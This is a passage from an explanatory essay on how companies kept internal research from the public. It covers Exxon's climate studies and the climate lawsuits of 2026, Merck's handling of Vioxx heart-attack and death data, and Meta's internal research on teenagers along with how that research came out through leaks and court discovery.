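No court had ordered Exxon to hand over anything for these stories. More than a year later, in January 2017, a Massachusetts judge ruled that the company had to release decades of internal climate change documents (Reuters, *Exxon Has to Release Decades of Internal Climate Change Documents, a Massachusetts Judge Rules*, 2017). As with the cigarette makers, outsiders obtained documents informally before the much larger legal demand.

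The exposure lag is 38 years if counted from Black's briefing to the 2015 stories, but it is much shorter for the science itself. A 1985 projection by the Exxon scientist Brian Flannery and an academic co-author, Martin Hoffert, scored 99% for temperature over time, the highest of all. The US Department of Energy published it in a volume that same year. Anyone who read it could learn what an Exxon scientist expected, but not that the company's executives had privately heard much the same.

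### Exxon's answer

ExxonMobil (2015) replied that activists had "deliberately cherry-picked statements" to suggest that its researchers had reached firm conclusions decades ago. The company said it had openly supported climate science for nearly 40 years, with partners including the Department of Energy, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford. It said its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications, and that the IPCC had chosen some of these scientists to help write its reports. It said its researchers recognized how unsettled the science was at the time, which "mirrored global understanding". It denied cutting its carbon dioxide research to make room for climate denial, and attributed the cuts to the fall in oil prices.

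ExxonMobil invited critics to read the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which covers 187 texts, including internal papers, scientific publications and "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times written like opinion columns. They found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt.

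The study answers the complaint about cherry-picking well, because it covered the documents the company itself had offered in its defence. Its weakness is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999. Exxon did the internal research, but Mobil ran many of the advertisements, so those advertisements can't show that Exxon contradicted itself. This objection doesn't apply after the merger, when the combined company had Exxon's research and kept promoting doubt.

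ExxonMobil called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for it. Supran and Oreskes say in Harvard's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, an opinion article, that the money came from a Harvard faculty fund. The company also claimed that its critics had admitted they were wrong to accuse it of hiding its research and had moved to a new argument. The study partly supports this claim. It concludes that ExxonMobil helped to advance climate science through its academic publications, but also that the company misled the public.

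### Contradiction more than secrecy

ExxonMobil and its critics largely agree on the main point. The company says its knowledge mirrored the world's, and the 2023 study found the same. This contradicts the strong version of the charge, that Exxon discovered global warming and hid it. It also makes the company's later statements harder to excuse, because executives dismissed the models as speculation while the company's own scientists were publishing them.

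The defence that everything was in the journals is also limited, because publishing a finding for specialists does not correct a misleading statement to everybody else. The advertisements addressed newspaper readers, few of whom would read a Department of Energy volume on carbon dioxide. The objection to them looks like a complaint about misleading claims rather than a "pure omission", in the terms of the Federal Trade Commission's tractor decision.

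ExxonMobil was closer to silent about how much carbon the world could still emit while limiting warming to about 2°C. Estimates of that limit for 2015 to 2100, based on five company studies from 1982 to 2005, range from 251 to 716 billion tonnes. Recent calculations give 442 to 651 billion. Such a limit could leave an oil company with reserves it can never sell, known as stranded assets. Supran and Oreskes found stranded assets discussed in 24 documents but in none of the advertorials. Supran and colleagues know of no time when ExxonMobil alerted investors or the public to the limit.

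Exxon's case therefore differs from that of the cigarette makers. Alan Rodgman's reports on smoke and cancer stayed in Reynolds's files for decades, and publishing them would have given other scientists new evidence. Exxon's memos would have added little to what climate scientists already knew in the 1980s. They matter mainly as evidence of what executives had been told when they spoke publicly, which is most useful to people suing them.

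### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Many US states, cities and counties are suing oil companies. Most of the suits accuse the companies of deceiving the public about climate change, and many seek money for floods, fires and other damage. Counts range from more than 30 similar suits in Woodruff's *Will Boulder’s climate lawsuit proceed?* to nearly 60 in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid to 'Escape Trial for Climate Deception'* (2026). The companies deny wrongdoing. New York State separately sued Exxon for investor fraud, and Exxon won at trial.

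The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. The two sides spent five years disputing whether the case belonged in state or federal court. In April 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court left it in state court, and in May 2025 Colorado's highest court voted 5–2 to let the case proceed. The companies appealed again, and the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on October 5, 2026.

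The companies, backed by the Trump administration, argue that pollution crossing state borders is a federal matter and that a local jury cannot set national energy policy. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for harm that deceptive marketing helped cause, and is not trying to regulate emissions. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to the states' cases against tobacco companies. The companies' lawyer answered that the tobacco cases involved "a more traditional misrepresentation claim" and consumers who were injured quite directly. Kagan said she was still waiting to see the distinction, because Boulder's complaint "talks a lot about misrepresentations".

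Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The justices could also decide that the case reached them too early. Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder climate lawsuit* (2026) reports that a decision is unlikely before spring 2027.

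Some other courts have not waited. On October 8, 2026, a New York appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of New York City's consumer-protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell and BP (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, 2026, *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling*). In Washington State, two tribes have permission to pursue their claims, and in November the companies were still seeking an immediate appeal, according to Riley (2026, *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order*).

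Massachusetts has gained more access to Exxon's files. Its attorney general sued the company in 2019 under the state's consumer-protection law, and the state's highest court refused to dismiss the case in 2022. By 2026 the two sides were fighting over discovery. The state wanted to question witnesses on hundreds of topics, some nearly 50 years old, and Exxon called the request a "massive fishing expedition" (Manganis, 2026, *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*).

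The state's filings have already made new material public. Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article hostile to the company, describes two items from an April filing. The first is testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in Exxon's former programme to make fuel from algae, that the claims in a company press release were "patently false" and that he had told the company so. The second is a 1992 paper which found that thinner Arctic ice would make offshore drilling easier and cheaper.

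Weissman's testimony, if accurate, describes an internal warning that the public never heard. The 1992 paper, however, may not have been secret. *Impacts of climate change on resource management in the north*, the record of a Canadian-American symposium, lists a presentation of a paper on offshore petroleum operations that may be the same one. In October, Kusnetz (2026) reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the state's court filings included further undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations.

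## What did Merck know about Vioxx, and why did the regulator not stop it sooner?

A US drug maker must give the Food and Drug Administration its trial results before it can sell a new drug. The cigarette makers and Exxon had no such duty, so the case of Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows how much a strong regulator helps. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. About 20 million Americans reportedly took it, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, according to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then the FDA had held the first strong evidence of that risk for more than four years.

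### What Merck suspected before approval

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling. COX-1 protects the stomach and helps blood to clot, so blocking it can cause bleeding ulcers. Vioxx blocked COX-2 but not COX-1. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, and its only advantage was that it harmed the stomach less.

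Vioxx might carry a higher risk of heart attack than the older drugs for two reasons. The older drugs might protect against heart attacks by reducing clotting, as aspirin does, while Vioxx would not. Vioxx might also cause clots, because it lowered the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and keeps clots from forming.

Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, told the Senate committee that Merck scientists were discussing the first possibility by November 1996. In early 1997 one of them wrote that if a trial excluded aspirin, patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, and that this result would "kill the drug". Singh added that nobody knew then that Vioxx itself might cause heart attacks.

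Merck gave the FDA the prostacyclin data behind the second possibility in 1998, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing Merck wrote for a later FDA committee. The same briefing describes eight trials with about 5,400 patients, in which Vioxx users had serious clotting events about as often as users of older painkillers. The relative risk was 0.92, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the trials could not rule out a substantial increase in risk.

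### VIGOR

In January 1999 Merck began a much larger trial called VIGOR, mainly to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. The Vioxx dose was 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and patients could not take aspirin. Patients on Vioxx had 54% fewer ulcers, perforations and bleeds than those on naproxen. But 45 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 19 on naproxen.

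Merck explained the difference in heart attacks by saying that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true, but the size of the difference made it doubtful. The full data contained 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), which had several Merck employees among its authors, cites an analysis suggesting that naproxen's protection was unlikely to explain the whole difference.

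Doctors who read about VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 got an incomplete count, with 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, a formal warning from the journal's editors about the article, worked out what the omission changed:

| Patients | Heart attacks as published (Vioxx / naproxen) | Relative risk | With the three added | Relative risk |
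|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 / 4 | 4.25 | 20 / 4 | 5.00 |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin | 9 / 4 | 2.25 | 12 / 4 | 3.00 |

The overall result barely changed. The second row was more important, because the article had concluded that the risk differed between patients who needed aspirin for their hearts and those who did not. All three missing heart attacks were in patients who did not need aspirin. Even with them included, the 95% interval for this group was 0.91 to 12.78, which still narrowly includes 1, the value for no effect.

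The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001 but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them in the article. In November 2005 they saw a memorandum that lawyers had obtained by subpoena. It was dated July 5, 2000, and indicated that at least two authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also learned from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

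Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, and ten co-authors from outside the company also defended the article. Researchers often set a cut-off in advance so that they can't pick a convenient date later. But according to Merck's critics, VIGOR used different cut-offs for heart and stomach events, and the one for heart events had no scientific justification.

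Merck had told the FDA about the three cases. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, dates the submission to August 2, 2000, more than three months before the article appeared. The FDA posted the full count online on February 8, 2001. The exposure lag for the heart attacks, counted from the July memorandum, was therefore about seven months, compared with 43 years for Alan Rodgman's Reynolds report on smoking. Outsiders did not learn until 2005 that the authors had known about the three cases.

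### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared an ordinary 25 mg dose with placebo, so naproxen could not affect the comparison. Trial 091 treated 692 patients with the disease for a year. Trial 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild memory or thinking problems, and Merck extended it from two years to four.

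According to Merck, an early look at both trials in March 2000 found no increase in reported cardiovascular events, and the company sent this result to the FDA in June. That was reasonable evidence for the naproxen explanation, but a year later the deaths were evidence against it.

*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from lawsuits to compare Merck's internal calculations with what it reported. On April 8, 2001, a Merck statistician combined the two trials and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 2.99 (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

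The hazard ratio here is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo, calculated at each point in the trial among patients still alive and under observation. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 3 means that patients on the drug are dying three times as fast. Overall, 3.2% of the Vioxx patients and 1.1% of the placebo patients died, which gives a similar ratio of about 2.9, but Merck's figure also adjusts for age and sex. The true values that fit the data reasonably well range from an increase of about half to almost a sixfold increase, and 1 is well outside that interval.

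In July 2001, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different numbers, 29 deaths on Vioxx against 17 on placebo. Merck concluded in the report that the deaths did not show a specific increased risk.

### Two ways of counting

Suppose a patient stops taking a trial drug because of high blood pressure and dies of a heart attack three months later. An intention-to-treat analysis counts that death against the drug, because it keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they keep taking the pills. An on-treatment analysis counts only deaths that occur while patients are taking the drug or soon afterwards, often within 14 days, so it leaves this death out.

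| Count | Trial 091 (Vioxx / placebo) | Trial 078 (Vioxx / placebo) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 / 3 | 21 / 9 | 34 / 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 / 8 | 15 / 9 | 29 / 17 |
| Kronmal's analysis of the complete data | – | – | 57 / 29 |

In trial 078, the on-treatment count removed six deaths from the Vioxx group and none from the placebo group. In trial 091, Merck instead included deaths up to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Together, the two rules cut the excess on Vioxx from 22 deaths to 12.

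Each rule is acceptable by itself. Psaty and Kronmal accept that on-treatment counting can better detect harms that occur only while patients take the drug. The extra placebo deaths in trial 091 also suggest that the April analysis overstated the risk. Kronmal's analysis of the complete data gave a lower hazard ratio of 2.13 (95% interval 1.36 to 3.33). But the plan for these trials called for intention-to-treat analysis of safety, and Merck had done that analysis three months before it sent the FDA the count that showed less risk.

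Merck's later conduct is harder to defend. Slides for an internal meeting in November 2001 covered the two trials and a third, similar to trial 091, that Merck had stopped early. They showed more than twice the risk of death on Vioxx by either method (2.43 times on treatment and 2.56 times by intention to treat), so the problem was now visible whichever method Merck used. On December 5 the FDA asked whether the trials' oversight bodies knew of the excess deaths and had considered whether it was ethical to continue trial 078. Merck described the differences as small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

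Merck also disclosed that trial 078 had no data and safety monitoring board, the independent group that checks results during a trial and can recommend stopping it. Local ethics boards oversaw the trial, but Merck had not given them the death figures because it saw no safety issue. The trial ran for about two more years, during which 20 more people died on Vioxx and 12 more on placebo. Merck sent the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

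The journal articles on the trials did little to clarify the pattern. The article on trial 091 reported nine "non-drug related" deaths on Vioxx and two on placebo. The article on trial 078 appeared in 2005, after the withdrawal, and readers had to add up its figures to find that there were 41 deaths on Vioxx and 20 on placebo. Neither article tested whether the difference could be due to chance, and both called the drug well tolerated.

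Merck also influenced much of the other published work on Vioxx. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* summarizes a companion study by Joseph Ross and colleagues, who examined 250 court records. In 16 of 20 early Vioxx studies, the published article listed an academic as lead author, but internal documents listed a Merck employee as author of the first draft. Merck also hired companies to write 72 review articles, and only half disclosed a financial tie between Merck and the named author. Merck's lawyer said the academics had helped draft and review the papers, and some of the academics told reporters they had done substantial work.

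### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The trial that ended Vioxx's sales, APPROVe, also tested the drug for a use other than arthritis, preventing new growths in the bowel. Merck gave 2,586 patients either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years. Bresalier and colleagues report confirmed clotting events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it about two months early, and Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004.

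Merck stressed that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use, but this claim looks weak. There were 22 events on Vioxx and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, and 24 and six afterwards. However, the researchers chose this split after seeing the data. They also stopped counting events 14 days after a patient's last dose, although 32% of Vioxx patients quit early, against 25% on placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, added at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most patients. It found that the relative risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death did not change substantially over time, and that the data were compatible with an early increase.

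One result in Merck's favour is that APPROVe did not repeat the excess of deaths seen in the Alzheimer's trials. In the 2005 analysis, ten patients had died in each group. But APPROVe's patients were much younger than those in the Alzheimer's trials, with an average age of 59, and there were few deaths to compare.

### What the FDA did with the data

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and held a public meeting of its advisers in February 2001, but did not change the Vioxx label until April 2002. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate hearing, complained that Merck marketed the drug aggressively during those 22 months while most doctors and patients did not know about the heart risk. The new label advised caution in patients with heart disease, but the FDA did not put VIGOR's heart attack findings in the "Warnings" section.

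David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, blamed the agency's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so it had a reason to deny mistakes, and the safety office had no power of its own. Graham testified that in August 2004 his superiors pressed him to soften a study linking high doses of Vioxx to heart attacks. The agency's acting head reportedly called him a maverick who ignored its protocols. Senator Grassley replied that Graham's own supervisor had praised the study.

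Graham also complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. That is a serious objection to the standard, but it doesn't explain the delay over VIGOR, where the difference in clotting events had already passed the usual 95% test (relative risk 2.38, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). The unresolved question was whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it.

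The Alzheimer's trials could have settled that argument, and the FDA saw part of the evidence. KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx* reports that in March 2002 preliminary figures showed 29 deaths among patients taking Vioxx and 15 among those taking placebo. Lourdes Villalba, an FDA scientist, saw no single trend in the deaths, except that more Vioxx patients had died of cardiovascular causes. Few outsiders knew of these figures before 2005, when Singh was surprised to find them on the FDA's website.

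So the regulator had a weakened version of the evidence and did too little with it. A threefold death rate would have been harder to dismiss than the ratio of about 1.7 in Merck's July 2001 report, but even that might not have ended sales. In February 2005, after seeing APPROVe's results, FDA advisers voted 17–15 that Vioxx's benefits still justified selling it despite the risks, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Arthritis sufferers may see relief with re-approval of Cox-2 pain relievers* (2005). Doctors and patients could have weighed the same risks and benefits in 2001 if someone had told them about the risks.

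### Merck's answers

Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, set out much of the company's defence in an online reply to Krumholz, Ross and colleagues' *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). He said that Merck had presented the missing VIGOR data at a public meeting of the FDA's advisers in February 2001. The dates support him on the heart attacks, and the FDA's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* analysed VIGOR's cardiovascular events. But his answer cannot cover the combined analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, because Merck's statistician did not write it up until two months after the meeting.

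Merck did give the FDA the revised data on those deaths, as it says, but it took about two years to do so. Psaty told reporters that the company spread the figures over several heavily qualified reports, which concealed the overall death rate.

Merck also objected that trial lawyers were paying its critics. ABA Journal's *Merck Ghostwriters Behind Favorable Vioxx Articles* cites a report that five of the six people who wrote the two 2008 papers had been paid consultants to Vioxx lawyers. Kronmal was one of them; Psaty had taken no part in the litigation. The payments are a good reason to check how the consultants chose and described the documents, but they do little to discredit the figure of 34 deaths against 12, because Merck's own statistician produced it.

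Mayer added that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases juries had decided by early 2007. Those verdicts deserve some weight, but each jury also had to decide whether Vioxx caused a particular person's heart attack, and a company can win on that question even if it withheld research.

### The settlement and the 2007 law

Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle with people who said that Vioxx had harmed them, slightly less than two years of the drug's sales at the 2003 rate. Its shareholders sued separately. The most revealing documents had come out before the settlement, through the lawsuits. The April 2001 analysis of deaths, for example, was an exhibit in a New Jersey trial in September 2005, about four and a half years after the statistician wrote it.

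Congress changed the rules for future trials with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, in effect from October 1, 2007. Psaty and Kronmal explain that the act requires companies to register all phase 2 to phase 4 trials of new drugs, from early tests of whether a drug works to studies after approval, and to submit the findings to a public database. Before the law, the FDA could hold trial results that doctors never saw.

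Such a law would have made it harder to stop a trial early without publishing its details, as Merck did with the third Alzheimer's study. It would have helped less with trial 078, which was still running when Merck found the excess deaths and so had no final results to submit. A public database also doesn't ensure that anyone analyses the numbers well. The journal articles on both main Alzheimer's trials gave death counts, but readers still had to add them up and test the difference themselves.

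## What did Meta's researchers find about teenagers, and how did it reach the public?

Merck had to give its trial results to a regulator before it could sell Vioxx, but social media companies have no such duty. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was called Facebook until October 2021. It surveyed hundreds of thousands of users about their moods, their bodies and how other people treated them online, and decided for itself who would see the results. Insiders exposed some of this research within two or three years. Lawsuits later brought out more, including a study that Meta had stopped.

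### Focus groups and a survey of teenagers

Some of the early research was very small. Fairplay, a group that campaigned against a version of Instagram for children, summarizes a US study of how girls compare their looks with other people's in *Research on Instagram and teens*. Researchers held a focus group with fifteen female users aged 13 to 21 who had low self-esteem or a poor body image. Ten users kept an online diary for five days, and seven of them gave interviews. The researchers concluded that girls who already felt low could fall into a "downward spiral" as they moved between their feed, other people's profiles and recommended posts, and that Instagram made the spiral worse. The study can suggest how harm happens but not how often, because the researchers chose girls who already had these problems.

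In 2019 the company also ran focus groups with 40 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in London and Los Angeles, most of whom it recruited because they had problems such as loneliness or negative mood. According to a slide based on these groups, teenagers blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression. The researchers then surveyed about 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Roughly one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

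Among teenagers in that survey who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States said the thoughts had started on Instagram. Fairplay's summary wrongly presents these as percentages of all teenagers. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, the company's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), put the share of all the surveyed teenagers at about 1%, which would be around 26 people.

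### "One in three teen girls"

The most famous finding comes from slides that Instagram staff shared internally in November 2019. One headline was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". By Fairplay's count the survey had 22,410 respondents, and it worked in three steps, which Facebook explained in notes it later added to the slides:

1. Users aged 13 and over answered yes-or-no questions about six problems, drawn at random from a longer list. The questions asked whether they had experienced the problem anywhere in the past 30 days, not just on Instagram.
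2. A user who answered yes to any of the six got follow-up questions about one of those problems.
3. The follow-up asked whether Instagram had made that problem better, made it worse or had no impact.

Fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the follow-up on body image. Of these, 22% said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it had no impact, which leaves about 32.5% who said it made things worse.

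So the one-in-three figure applies only to girls who had recently struggled with their body image. If half of all teenage girls had such a problem, the share of all girls would be about one in six. Raychoudhury complained that The Wall Street Journal, which published the finding in 2021, had not made the difference explicit, but the sentence she quotes from the newspaper says that the slide summarized research about girls "who experience the issues". The company's own researchers wrote the headline that left out this condition. The finding was worded more carefully in a March 2020 presentation, quoted by the website Her Circle, which said that 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to bad feelings they already had about their bodies.

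Meta's objection to the sample size is sound. Even if exactly 150 girls had answered, and they were a random sample of girls with body image problems, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points either way. The true share could then be anywhere from about 25 to 40%. The gap between "worse" and "better" also falls just short of the usual test for statistical significance. And the sample was not random, because the researchers did not correct for users who ignored the survey or for the way it steered people into follow-up questions.

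The company also objected that the survey could not establish cause and effect because it asked people for their own opinion of what Instagram did to them. A girl may blame the app for a feeling she would have had anyway, or fail to notice a real effect. In its notes, Facebook called the causal wording in its researchers' headlines "myopic".

However, the company used the same survey to defend itself. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said it made things better and 13% said worse. These answers are also self-reports from small groups, so if the survey is too weak to show that Instagram harms girls, it can't show that Instagram helps them either. It does show that a sizeable minority of girls with body image problems blamed the app, and Instagram's staff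 took this seriously enough to recommend changes.

### The larger surveys

The complaint about small samples does not apply to two other studies in the leaked documents. In March and April 2020, the company surveyed about 100,000 people in nine countries and compared their answers with what they had seen on Instagram. People who saw more celebrities in their feed, or more posts with many likes, tended to feel worse when they compared themselves with others. The researchers also tested hiding like counts. This reduced negative comparison by about 2%, which suggests that like counts were a small part of the problem.

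In February 2021 the company asked 50,590 people in ten countries about their appearance. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their looks with other people's on Instagram, and 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. Among users of all ages, the figures were 33% and 26%. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers noted that many girls felt bad about their appearance "independent of Instagram", but the percentages are far too high to reflect only a few unhappy girls.

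### The survey of unwanted experiences

From June 27 to July 8, 2021, Instagram surveyed users about what had happened to them on the app. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, almost 240,000 people answered questions about 22 kinds of bad experience, from misinformation to unwanted sexual advances. In the survey slides, which became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explains that an existing measure covered only experiences that broke its rules. The new list came from everything users complained about.

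The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* gives results for users aged 13 to 15 from what appears to be the same 2021 survey. Over a single week, 27% saw someone being bullied, and 21% felt worse after comparing themselves with other people. Unwanted sexual advances reached 13% of them, and 8.4% came across posts about self-harm.

Self-report is a smaller weakness here, because a teenager can judge whether an advance was unwanted more reliably than whether Instagram caused her depression. The company's spokesman objected that the survey had not defined such advances precisely, so some answers may refer to clumsy flirting and others to serious abuse. The survey also cannot show whether any of these experiences had lasting effects.

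Meta's published figures gave a much milder picture because they measured prevalence, the share of all content views that involve posts breaking the rules. A low prevalence can be accurate and still mislead. If 5 in every 10,000 posts break the rules and these turn up at random, a teenager who sees 1,000 posts a week has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one that week. Prevalence also leaves out unwanted advances that break no rule.

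### The study Meta stopped

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment called Project Mercury to test how leaving Facebook affects people. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) cites internal documents in which participants who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with other people.

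School districts suing Meta claim that the company then stopped further work and never disclosed the result. They say Meta internally attributed the finding to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. HackerNoon reports that one employee privately insisted the evidence was valid, and that Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

An experiment like this is better evidence of cause than a survey, because researchers change people's use of Facebook and observe what follows. Meta's objection still has some force, because participants know they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. The result also concerns Facebook users in general rather than teenagers on Instagram.

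Outside researchers have found much the same. A Stanford and New York University study of 2,844 people, summarized by CORDIS, found that a month off Facebook made users happier, though less informed about the news. Wakerell-Cruz's *6-week Facebook, Instagram break linked to improved mental health* describes a Stanford study of about 36,000 users, some of whom were paid to leave for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Those who left Facebook reported better emotional well-being, with a weaker effect for Instagram. These results make it less likely that Project Mercury's finding was a fluke, although expectations could have influenced all three studies. Like Exxon's climate models, Project Mercury's finding matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew when it spoke in public, in this case to parents and Congress. LegalReader quotes the plaintiffs' accusation that Meta "lied to Congress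 about what it knew".

### Haugen, Béjar and the virtual-reality researchers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, which reported the Instagram research that September, and she testified to the Senate in October.

Facebook replied on September 26 that it had not hidden the research and had talked publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of social media for more than a decade. But discussing social media in general is not the same as publishing the studies. Three days later, the company gave Congress two sets of slides and posted them online with its own critical notes. The Journal then published both sets and four more. According to Techyes, a Journal reporter said that Facebook had posted its versions only minutes after the newspaper gave it an hour's notice.

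Arturo Béjar was a Facebook engineering director from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He first tried to change the company from inside by emailing Chris Cox, the chief product officer. He described the gap between Meta's published prevalence figures and what users reported, and wrote that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates". He testified to Congress in November 2023 and has since been a witness against Meta in three trials. In one of them, Meta asked the judge to bar his testimony because he had deleted Signal messages, and she refused.

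In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research into children's safety in its virtual-reality products. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given documents to Congress. The group alleged that company lawyers had screened sensitive studies and blocked or altered some of them. Meta and its opponents have also fought in court over whether legal privilege protects the lawyers' part in its research. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 virtual-reality studies on social issues since 2022, but a company can approve many studies and still stop the ones it fears. The researchers' account is better evidence of how Meta controlled the work than of how often children are harmed in virtual reality.

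### What discovery added to the leak

The Journal's reporting in 2021 led state attorneys general to investigate the company (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In 2023, 29 states sued together in federal court, and nine attorneys general sued separately. School districts and families brought thousands of other cases. Through discovery, these plaintiffs got files that no employee had leaked.

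| Research | When Meta had the result | How it came out | Exposure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image survey | November 2019 | Haugen's documents, September 2021 | 22 months |
| Survey of unwanted experiences | July 2021 | Béjar, November 2023 | 28 months |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | Court filing, November 2025 | About five years |

The leak was faster, and the misreading of "one in three" came to light within weeks because outsiders could examine whole slide presentations. The leak also included some business research, such as a March 2021 study of whether the company was losing teenagers to TikTok.

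Legal discovery was slower, but it revealed more about the company's decisions. At a trial in Los Angeles, lawyers showed the jury an internal document with the argument that to win over teenagers, the company had to "bring them in as tweens". A second document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age is 13. In the federal case, the states cited a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". They also accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly praising a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break, even though very few of them used it.

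These documents show more about what executives wanted than the leaked slides do. They are less useful for judging how much harm Instagram does, because a wish to attract young users is not evidence that the product makes them ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which pages to show. In the federal trial, both sides cited the same survey. The states pointed to the one in five teenagers who felt worse after using the apps, while Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positively.

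### The verdicts of March 2026

On March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors found the violation wilful because Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Béjar was a key witness. Of the verdicts on young users' safety, this one is the most directly relevant to companies withholding what they know, although it concerns exploitation more than the body image research.

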